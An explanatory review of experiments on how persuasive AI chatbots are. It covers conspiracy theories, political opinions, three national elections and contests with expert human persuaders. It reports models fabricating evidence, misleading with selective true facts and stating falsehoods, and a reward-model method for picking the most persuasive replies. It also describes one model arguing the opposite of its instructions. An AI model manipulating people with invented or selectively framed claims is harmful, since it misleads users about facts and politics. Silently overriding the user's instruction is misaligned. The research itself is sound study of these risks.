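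The persuasive conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second, compared with the chat about pets. That is a little over half the effect in *Just the Facts*. The shortage of evidence may not explain the whole difference, because these samples also included people who were less sure of their theories. The conversation also lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list of facts, which gave general information about the event rather than answering the person's own suspicion.

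After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on evidence than it does against older theories. It more often urged caution about unknowns, asked open questions and recommended reliable sources. More was known in the Kirk case, and those conversations resembled the ones about older theories. Belief fell by about the same amount in both cases, which complicates the conclusion that facts are essential. The believers also had little evidence, and pointing that out may have been enough to lower their belief.

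It is less clear whether these shifts made people's beliefs more accurate. The model had little more information than the participants did, and sometimes less. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model's output included the false claim that nobody had killed him. Excluding these conversations barely changes the immediate effects, but they show that a model can be confidently wrong about recent events. The conversation about Trump did not increase trust in the official explanation. An increase would have been odd, because officials had hardly offered an explanation.

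The team also examined whether people became more sceptical of later theories. Two months after the first experiment, another man was charged with trying to assassinate Trump. People who had talked to the persuasive model had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this second attempt would stay hidden from most people. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church. It seemed to lower belief in popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for which participants had returned. These mixed results are weak evidence that the conversations made people more sceptical in general.

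### The same method in reverse

In all of these experiments, the model argued against the conspiracy theory. If it persuades by supplying relevant facts, a model that invents facts or picks them selectively might be just as effective at convincing people to believe the theory. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults.

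Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for and against it. The team kept only people whose credence was between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned a model to argue that the theory was true or that it was false. This design avoids comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who differ in many other ways, but the results apply only to people who had not made up their minds.

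The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed and instructions that allowed it to make up evidence. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by just under 14 points when the model argued for it and fell by about 12 points when the model argued against it. One person's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the model cited supposed classified documents and laboratory findings.

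In the second experiment, OpenAI's ordinary GPT-4o promoted the theories about as readily and was about as persuasive. A fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models at the time. The table shows results, rounded to whole points, for the three that usually followed instructions to promote a theory. The last column is the truth advantage, which counts every theory as false.

| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | Truth advantage |
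|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 14 | 12 | −2 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | 12 | 13 | +1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 17 | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16 | 25 | +9 |
| Grok 4 | 21 | 19 | −2 |

Models are sometimes more persuasive when they argue for the truth and sometimes when they argue against it. This fits the repeated-advice experiments, where the truth had a clear advantage only among confident people. Nobody has run the equivalent test for conspiracy beliefs, in which models would try to persuade firm sceptics that a conspiracy is real.

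Treating every theory as false is also a simplification. The theories included claims about the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which experts still debate. In "debunking" some participants' theories, the AI may have argued too confidently for one side of an open question.

The averages also hide a difference in the size of individual shifts. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, about twice the share who moved that far when it argued in favour. Small and medium shifts were more common when it argued in favour. So the model led many people to think a theory might be true, and persuaded a smaller number to abandon one almost completely. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who starts at 55 can fall by 55 points but rise by only 45. The pattern did appear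 again with the newer models.

A model could move some people much further than others. The team estimated how far apart a person's ratings of a theory would be after hearing the case for it and after hearing the case against it. The gap was about 18 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39 for the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI moved further in both directions, whereas those who used it often moved less. Political views made no reliable difference.

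### What two persuaded groups can show

None of the four experiments had a neutral group to show how far ratings would have drifted anyway. Counting an upward drift as positive,

observed rise = effect of arguing for the theory + drift

observed fall = effect of arguing against the theory − drift

Adding the sizes of the two groups' shifts cancels any drift common to both. In the first experiment, the groups ended up about 26 points further apart than they began. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is a sound estimate of the model's total influence, which averages 13 points in each direction.

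Subtracting one effect from the other doubles any drift in belief that would have happened without persuasion. If belief would have fallen by 1 point anyway, the real effects would be about 15 points for the theory and 11 against it, and the truth advantage would be −4 instead of −2. The drift is probably small because the participants started near the middle of the scale, where regression to the mean should have little effect. But people who have just written down their doubts about a theory might well reconsider it unprompted. The experiments show convincingly that models can substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories, but they provide weaker evidence that raising and lowering belief are equally easy. Demand effects, which a neutral group would not remove, could also have widened the gap between the two groups.

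### Telling the model to use only accurate information

In the third experiment, the team told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. It didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these conversations, it often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14 points.

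In the other 85% of conversations, the model still raised belief by roughly 7 to 8 points, which was only 64% of the rise without the instruction. Across both kinds of conversation, belief rose by perhaps 4 or 5 points, compared with 12 in the second experiment. Arguments against the theories remained as effective as before.

The team ran the second and third experiments separately, so participants were not randomly assigned between them, and those in the third were about eleven years younger on average. The team also did not preregister the third experiment and calls all of its results exploratory. Within that experiment, however, the team randomly assigned which side the model took, and arguing against the theory was clearly more effective than arguing for it, an advantage it had lacked without the short instruction.

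That advantage was limited because a model can mislead people without saying anything false, which psychologists call paltering. It can choose suggestive facts, leave out their context and arrange them so that a false conclusion seems to follow. For example, the US government did keep files on the Kennedy assassination secret for decades, and a listener who hears only that may infer a plot.

Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, seems to have been common even when the model was free to lie. In all three experiments, an AI fact-checker with web access rated most of the model's claims in favour of the theories as accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. Checking claims one at a time, as researchers also do in the political experiments, would therefore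 miss much of the problem.

The newer models give another reason to doubt that persuasion depends on lying. When promoting a theory, Gemini made false claims 89% of the time and Claude 41% of the time, yet Claude raised belief by more. This suggests that inventing most of its evidence doesn't make a model much more persuasive, but the comparison proves little because it covers so few models and Gemini also more often declined to promote the theory.

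### A model that mostly declined

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, behaved very differently from the others. When instructed to promote the theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations, openly refused in 16%, and argued against the theory in 63%. As a result, belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people whose chatbot was meant to raise it. Only 4% of the model's claims in these conversations were false.

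The other three models complied between 88% and 97% of the time, with their developers' default safeguards in place. A capable model evidently can refuse this kind of instruction, but only if its developer makes it do so. The experiment used one style of instruction, so it didn't test how GPT-5.2 would respond to someone who kept trying different ones. Someone it refused could also switch to a model that complies.

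GPT-5.2 also made a choice on the user's behalf by arguing the opposite case, which changes people's beliefs in a way that an open refusal does not. That change is welcome when the theory is false, but the model has to be right about which theories are false.

### Undoing the damage

Because the experiments deliberately exposed people to falsehoods, everyone who had heard the case for a theory also received a correction. They first read that the AI might have used fabricated information and confirmed that they understood this. A new instance of GPT-4o then went through the earlier conversation with them and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by about 18 points, to a few points below its starting level. The second experiment gave a similar result with a smaller drop.

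So a belief that a chatbot has just created is not especially hard to correct, but the conditions in this study were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes and addressed the exact claims the person had heard. The researchers also admitted the deception and had just asked participants to acknowledge that they had probably heard false claims. Some may have lowered their ratings mainly because of that request. Outside an experiment, someone misled by a chatbot may never find out, or may hear the correction from a source they trust less. The researchers did not contact participants again, so it is unknown whether any of the original persuasion came back.

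People's ratings of the two kinds of chatbot are little help in identifying the misleading one. In the first experiment, participants thought the model promoting the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. But in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, participants rated the model arguing against the theory somewhat better. Costello and colleagues emphasise the first result in their discussion, but the two results together don't support a firm conclusion about which model people rate more highly.

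### From beliefs to posts

In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share each one. Nobody actually posted anything. After models argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would probably post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably post against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok argued for a theory, the proportion who would probably post in support rose by only about 9 points with each model, and neither increase was quite statistically significant.

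The team interprets this as a truth advantage in what people say publicly, though there was none in what they privately believed. People may worry more about their reputation when they share a dubious claim than when they entertain it. Changes in belief and in sharing were moderately correlated, at 0.41 when models argued for the theory and 0.34 when they argued against it.

The lack of a neutral group matters more for posts than it did for beliefs. Some people who have written one post supporting a conspiracy theory may decide not to write another when asked again, whatever they discussed in between. If that happened to 8 people in every hundred, the real effects on supportive posts would be about 16 points in each direction, and the asymmetry would vanish. The team found that the asymmetry was just as large among people whose beliefs had not moved toward the model's side. They take this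 as a sign that sharing has its own dynamics, but a general drift away from posting about conspiracies would produce the same pattern. A comparison group that wrote the same two posts, with a conversation about cats and dogs in between, would separate the two explanations.

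## Political opinions in the 19-model experiments and the election studies

Unlike the conspiracy experiments, experiments on political opinions mostly record agreement ratings, so they measure changes in support, not in credence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, reports the largest set of these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025, using 707 political issues. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but these were 42,357 individuals, many of whom took part more than once.

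Each participant received an issue at random, rated their agreement with three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. A model then argued for a position the researchers had chosen in advance. Participants could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterward, participants rated the same statements again.

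The effect is the difference in average final rating between this group and a control group that had no persuasive conversation, adjusted for the first ratings. The samples were large enough to make the estimates quite stable. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.4 to 8.6 points in all three experiments. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, and people who never sign up for paid surveys might respond differently. Reweighting the sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education barely changed the estimates.

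### A conversation or a short text

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message from the model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and the conversation 3.6 points more. (The paper gives GPT-4o's advantage as 41%, but 2.9 is 48% of 6.1.)

A text that takes about a minute to read had roughly two thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation. Costello and colleagues estimated a similar share, 79%, for a single tailored message against a conspiracy theory. The conversations contained much more material than the messages, so the comparison can't show how much of their advantage came from the chance to reply.

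A month after the first experiment, the team asked participants for their ratings again. Among those who answered both times, the effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 (36% retained) in one set of conversations with GPT-4o and from 9.0 points to 3.8 (42% retained) in another.

The static message's effect fell less, from 6.1 points to 3.0, so after a month the conversation was only about 0.2 points ahead. The one-month estimate for the message is imprecise, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.5 points, but the conversation's advantage shrank by a statistically significant amount. Although conversation clearly persuades more on the day, this experiment provides no evidence that it leaves a larger change of opinion a month later.

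### What made the models more persuasive

According to the paper's abstract, training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. These are relative gains, and each amounts to at most about 3 points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Effect without it, in points | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in training (extrapolated) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
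| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Reward model, small open model | 5.9 | 3.0 | 51% |
| Reward model, small and large open models together | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Reward model, companies' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.1 | 36% |

The first row covers scale, the amount of computation used in a model's initial training on text. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), shifted people's opinions by 1.2 points, which could be chance. The largest open model, with 405 billion parameters, shifted them by 8.7 points. The team gave most of the open models the same further training in conversation, so scale is the most likely reason for the differences among them. In this group, a tenfold increase in computation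 was associated with 1.8 points more persuasion.

Among models that companies had refined in their own ways, the link between scale and persuasion nearly disappeared. A tenfold increase in computation was associated with only 0.3 points more persuasion (interval −1.2 to 1.9). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although outside estimates put both at a much larger scale. It also moved people 3.1 points more than the older GPT-4o, which was supposedly the same scale. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the later stages of training matter more than scale. That seems right for these models, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what changed between the two versions of GPT-4o. The prediction that each further tenfold increase in computation would add 1.6 points is also shaky, because it extends a trend that was clear only among the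 open models.

Giving models information about a person in advance made them only slightly more persuasive. The team gave models the person's first rating and written reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender, party and other details. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than 1. But even a model without this information could learn about the person from their replies, so this is a weaker test of whether responding to their particular concerns matters.

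The team wrote eight sets of instructions for the models. The best approach was to present plenty of facts and evidence, and the second best beat a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible by 1.4 points. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, a method from door-to-door campaigning in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. The team cautions that such methods may suit human persuaders better than AI.

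### How a reward model selects replies

The team also tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. In the first, open models were trained to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

The second method left the persuading model unchanged and used a separate reward model to choose among its replies. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

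With a small Llama model of 8 billion parameters, the effect rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, about the same as the older GPT-4o's. This increase appears to be the source of the 51% figure, which is high partly because the small model's initial effect was low. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is slightly larger in points but only 36% in relative terms.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use this technique to build highly persuasive systems. However, the small model's replies were chosen by a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, and anyone copying the method would need a comparable model. The companies' own models gained only 0.6 points from the technique, perhaps because their candidate replies were so similar that choosing among them made less difference.

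To estimate the maximum combined effect of these methods, the team used a statistical model to predict which combinations would persuade best, then examined the 500 conversations it ranked highest. These moved people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2, but these exclude everyone who already agreed and had less room to move.

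### Do more claims persuade?

The methods that raised persuasion also tended to raise claim density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The team estimates that claim density accounts for 44% of the differences in persuasion between their conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models.

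A language model counted the claims, and its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It is harder to establish that more claims cause more persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also make arguments more specific and relevant. In the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues, a model that kept its answers brief made a third fewer claims and was at least as persuasive. Claim density may therefore be partly a sign of well-supported arguments rather than a cause of persuasion, and the same caution applies when researchers use it to explain why AI persuades better than humans.

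### Why accuracy fell

Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations and used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. It rated 81% of them above 50, which the team counted as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the fact-checkers' ratings.

Accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

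The same changes increased the number of both true and false claims, so the results don't show that false claims persuade better. The instruction to use facts took GPT-4o from roughly 10 claims per conversation at 78% accuracy to 25 at 62%. That is about 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims in the first case, and 15 or 16 accurate and 9 or 10 inaccurate in the second. The additional true claims alone could make the second conversation more persuasive. The additional false ones might be a by-product, if a model that has to produce many facts runs out of those it knows well.

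Two of the team's analyses favour this explanation. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the team controlled for the total number of claims. And when the team told the large Llama model to make up information, it persuaded people by 0.7 points less than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be chance. This second test is weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

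Models can also become more accurate without becoming much more persuasive. Training the open models to imitate persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by about 5 percentage points but barely changed their persuasiveness. To test whether accuracy itself affects persuasion, researchers would need to hold the number of claims constant and randomly vary whether they were true.

Even if the inaccurate claims don't make a conversation more persuasive, people are still exposed to them. The most persuasive conversations averaged 22.5 claims, about 7 of them inaccurate, compared with about 1 inaccurate claim in an average conversation. The study did not test whether people came to believe the inaccurate claims.

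### Three elections

People have often thought more about which of two presidential candidates to choose than about a single policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could also influence that choice in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which reports experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Nature* also published the reviewers' comments and the team's replies, under the title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

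In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). They then had a three-round conversation with a model that supported one randomly chosen candidate. Half of the conversations were about the policy issue that mattered most to the participant, and half were about the personal quality they valued most in a candidate. The model was given the participant's preference and instructions to be respectful and rely on facts. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers had told them it was neutral. They learned that it wasn't before election day.

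Like the experiments in which AI argued for and against conspiracy theories, this one had no neutral control group, so the difference between the two groups combines the effects of persuasion in opposite directions. Candidate preference shifted by about 3 points. In a separate experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts, support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, a far less familiar issue, shifted by 10 to 23 points depending on the subgroup.

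The team also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. For each candidate, the table gives the share choosing that candidate among people who had heard the case for them, minus the share among people who had heard the case for the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
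| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

A single conversation had a smaller effect than these figures suggest, because they combine shifts in opposite directions. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who heard the case for her, and the rest of the 3.1-point difference came from the other group moving away from her. The election results are therefore not directly comparable with those from the UK, where Hackenburg and colleagues compared people who heard one side's case with a control group.

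In their replies to reviewers, Lin and colleagues say in one place that the effects in Canada and Poland were two to three times as large as in the United States, and in another that they were an order of magnitude larger. The voting figures are much closer to the first. The researchers think Americans moved less because they had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris.

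In the US experiment, the models also had to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the rival's supporters from voting. Encouragement raised the stated likelihood of voting by 2.4 points among Harris supporters and 2.6 points among Trump supporters, but discouragement had no detectable effect.

The team contacted the American participants again before the election, an average of 41 days later, and 84% responded. About a third of the effect on candidate preference remained, or roughly 1 point. A similar share, 36 to 42%, remained in the UK experiment, where the original shift was much larger.

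### Whose claims were accurate

The model arguing for Trump made more inaccurate claims than the one arguing for Harris, according to both the AI search service Perplexity and a politically balanced group of people. The same gap appeared in opening messages generated with 12 different models. In Canada and Poland, models supporting the right-leaning candidate were also less accurate.

The model supporting Trump was less accurate than the one supporting Harris and, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Conversations about policy were also more accurate and more persuasive than those about personal qualities. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that dishonesty has limited benefits, but they did not vary accuracy at random, and the candidates and topics differed in many other ways.

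Some of the ratings also count one-sided claims as inaccurate. One model cited economic growth under Trump as proof of his competence, and Perplexity marked this as inaccurate because much of the growth continued trends from the Obama years. That is a fair criticism of the argument, but the model omitted context rather than stating something false. The accuracy gap between the two sides may therefore reflect differences in emphasis as well as false statements.

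### Objections from the reviewers

The first version of the paper covered only the United States. Reviewers objected that it relied on a narrow set of models and that its evidence about which strategies worked was correlational. The team responded by adding the Canadian and Polish experiments, which used several models that did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

In both Canada and Poland, instructing the model not to use facts or evidence reduced its effect on candidate preference. In Canada, the share choosing Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after the ordinary conversation in his favour and by 2.5 after the one without facts. In Poland, the effects on vote choice did not differ clearly between versions. A Polish version that avoided tailoring its arguments to the individual was about as persuasive as the ordinary one, which is consistent with the small gains from personalisation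 in the UK.

One reviewer found the version without facts confusing because its instructions also banned rationality and critical thinking, and asked to see what the model had written. The final supplement includes an example, which helps readers judge whether the conversations made sense. But the instructions removed reasoning along with facts, as they did in the similar test on conspiracy theories.

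In their signed review, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu questioned whether it was surprising that the models were polite and factual, since their instructions told them to be. The team tested this in Poland with a version that had no advice on how to persuade. It used much the same style, but with fewer stories, and was 1.8 points less persuasive, with an interval from 6.3 points less to 2.7 points more. The models therefore seem to use this style by default, though the interval is wide enough that the detailed instructions may have made them more persuasive.

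Another objection was that someone who moves from 100 to 98 on the preference scale will still vote the same way. Some participants did change their answer to the voting question, which partly addresses this objection, but they gave that answer minutes after the conversation. The team did not measure actual votes, and had told participants about the persuasion beforehand to avoid influencing the election.

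A reviewer also worried that so many statistical tests would produce some false positives. The team first replied that the main outcomes were few and chosen in advance, then added a correction for multiple tests and labelled the exploratory analyses as such. The main conclusions did not change.

The reviewers disagreed somewhat about how alarming the results were. One suggested that a civil and fairly accurate chatbot might compare well with cable news and social media, and the team replaced its references to a threat to democracy with more neutral wording. Another pointed out that people who agree to discuss politics with an AI in a paid survey may be unusually open to persuasion. The team accepted this and added that campaigns would struggle to get a rival's supporters, whose views shifted most, to talk to their chatbot. Political chats are also rare in ordinary chatbot use, so few voters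 would have such a conversation by chance.

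## AI against debaters and canvassers, and what remained ten months later

The experiments on policies and elections measured how far an AI can shift people's views, but did not compare it with skilled humans. The paid quiz compared AI only with amateurs working for small bonuses. Earlier comparisons with more capable people had mostly found AI and humans about equally persuasive. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an experiment with 4,955 people, written messages from GPT-4 rivalled those of persuasion experts and beat them on some issues. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies in which AI was about as persuasive as humans on average, though the results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether there was a conversation.

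Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders so far, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with AI models or with 295 human persuaders, some of them experts. The researchers published the paper in June 2026 and added a follow-up survey when they revised it in November.

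### Who the human persuaders were

The random laypeople came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, as did the people they tried to persuade. The tournament winners also came from Prolific but had got through four rounds of an online persuasion contest. During the contest, they learned only whether they had advanced, not how much they had changed anyone's views.

The elite debaters were world championship competitors. Each held about five practice conversations with Prolific participants, roughly an hour and a half in total, to get used to the chat interface and to how ordinary people respond. They too got no feedback on how persuasive they had been. The professional canvassers were 19 people from a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week in advance and competed for the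 same prizes as the tournament winners, including bonuses of £1,000. The experts could choose their issues and research them beforehand.

The AI persuaders were six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. In the three experiments on political opinions, they were all told to provide information, the instruction that had worked best in the 19-model experiments. The two Claude models were the most persuasive, according to *Import AI 462*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders (Clark, 2026).

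Participants answered three questions about one of ten policies, and the average gave their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Each policy came with a stated drawback. A later state pension age, for example, would mean more people still doing demanding jobs in their late 60s. As each participant arrived, the software randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an active control, in which an AI discussed something non-political. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The two sides took turns, up to ten per conversation, and a typical political conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Participants then rated the policy again.

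### AI's lead over each group

The lead is the difference between AI's effect on agreement and the human group's effect.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

Compared with the control group, AI moved people about 12.8 points, nearly twice as far as the canvassers, who moved them 6.9. AI's lead was therefore about 5.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 7.5. The interval includes the added uncertainty from using only 19 canvassers to estimate how persuasive canvassers are in general.

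Participants were randomly assigned to their partners, so talking to an AI instead of a member of one of these human groups caused the larger changes in their ratings. The differences between the human groups need more caution, since nobody was randomly assigned to become a debater. Debaters may have persuaded better than laypeople because of their training, or because people who reach world championships were already unusually articulate.

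The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners despite their experience, perhaps because they do not normally work by typing and many of their skills may depend on voice and presence. Some features of the chat interface also held the humans back. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-generated text, but this also prevented persuaders from pasting in arguments they had prepared. Human persuaders also could not type while waiting for a reply, so they had to write every message from scratch while the other person waited.

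Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have slowed the humans. They also point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited, and that all the persuaders were strangers to their partners. A friend or family doctor has more standing than a stranger, so an AI that outperforms strangers might not outperform a friend or doctor.

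Fatigue does not seem to explain the result. Human persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but their later conversations were as effective as their earlier ones.

Dropouts are a more serious concern, because in the first two experiments fewer people left the AI and control groups than the human groups. Between 3.5% and 5% of participants in each experiment left after being matched with a partner but before giving a final rating. The team checked for bias with Lee bounds, which trim the group with fewer dropouts until the dropout rates match, first by removing its most persuaded members and then by removing its least persuaded. AI remained more persuasive than humans in both cases.

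### Coaching the debaters

For the second experiment, 43 of the elite debaters returned and received a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions and look through their own earlier conversations, each marked with how far the other person's opinion had moved. This was the first time any of them had learned how persuasive they were. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

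AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points, according to the June version of the paper, which Clark quotes. Its lead over debaters without coaching was only half a point larger. The two leads come from successive experiments, and the debaters who came back may have been keener, so the half-point difference is weak evidence that coaching helped at all. It is better evidence that a lack of feedback was not the debaters' main problem.

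More practice might have helped the debaters further. But if the AI's replies were better mainly because they contained more information, a debater could know what to write and still not have time to type it.

### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment tested this idea directly. Some participants talked to an AI that had to match the debaters' approximate message length and response time. The debaters had averaged 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply, or about 33 words a minute.

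Delaying a reply is easy, but the models did not reliably keep to a word limit. Some regularly wrote too much and others too little. The team therefore changed each model's target every day according to its average so far:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. If the debaters average 51 words per message and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring its final average down to 51.

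Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached expert debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, making it about as persuasive as they were. Participants were randomly assigned to the AI with or without the limits, so the limits caused the drop. Without the limits, the AI was more persuasive because it could write much longer messages and send them almost at once.

The experiment limited length and speed together, so it cannot separate their effects. It also doesn't show that the missing information caused the difference. A 51-word message has less room to acknowledge the other person's concerns, give an example or answer several objections at once, and a minute and a half of waiting might make people lose interest.

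One clue is that, in the June version of the paper, the limits lowered participants' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they felt they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well the AI understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by only 6 or 7 points, and participants rated the AI as more human. So people noticed the loss of information more than any loss of warmth. But these ratings are opinions, and people who had been less persuaded might have rated the arguments as weaker for that reason.

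Given this result, part of the AI's advantage might disappear in a spoken conversation, because people speak much faster than they type. But an AI can speak too, and nobody in these experiments tested it against experts by voice or video.

### Counting the claims

The team used software to extract every checkable claim from the persuaders' messages and verify it with a web search. The ordinary AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12.

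Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion (R² = 0.89). But this figure is based on averages for a small number of groups, so it is much less useful for explaining why one conversation succeeds and another fails. It is also correlational, like the similar result in the 19-model experiments, because the researchers never randomly assigned the number of claims.

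The June version also used a regression to compare AI and human conversations with similar numbers of claims. The AI's remaining lead was 0.9 points, with an interval from 3.0 points in its favour to 1.1 in the humans' favour. When the slowed AI was included, the humans led by 1.4 points. Either difference could be due to chance. These results fit the idea that AI persuades more by supplying more facts, but the regression cannot prove it, because the number of claims depends partly on how the conversation goes. An interested, open-minded person may keep the conversation going, hear more claims and also be easier to persuade.

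The size of the effect suggests that each further claim adds less than the one before. In the 19-model experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the slowed AI should have lost about 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but it lost only about 4. The team plots the number of claims on a logarithmic scale. If persuasion rises in line with that scale, going from 37 claims to about 114 would add only about 4 points, the same as going from 12 to 37.

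Outsiders can check these statistics but not the counts behind them. The researchers have published their data and 24 example conversations, but the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, does not allow them to share the other conversations. These often contain personal information, and someone could use records of which ones succeeded to train a more persuasive model. The second concern seems reasonable, because the 19-model experiments used such records to build a reward model.

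### Inaccurate claims that people did not notice

Persuasion tracked the total number of claims (R² = 0.89) more closely than the number of accurate claims (R² = 0.75). This would be expected if people responded to accurate and inaccurate claims in much the same way. If only accurate claims persuaded people, counting the inaccurate ones as well should have weakened the relationship. With so few groups to compare, though, the difference might not appear again in another set of persuaders.

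A separate result makes that interpretation more plausible. Participants could barely tell when a conversation was inaccurate, and the correlation between how accurate it was and how accurate they thought it was was only 0.05. Squared for comparison with the figures above, this is 0.0025, so actual accuracy accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's perceptions. This is also a correlation, so it doesn't show what caused people's impressions, but the question here is only whether they could tell accurate conversations from inaccurate ones.

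Someone who hears 37 claims about pensions or immigration in 14 minutes cannot check many of them, and the participants had little reason to try. Participants in the paid quiz seemed to grow wary of Claude, but only after it contradicted things they already knew.

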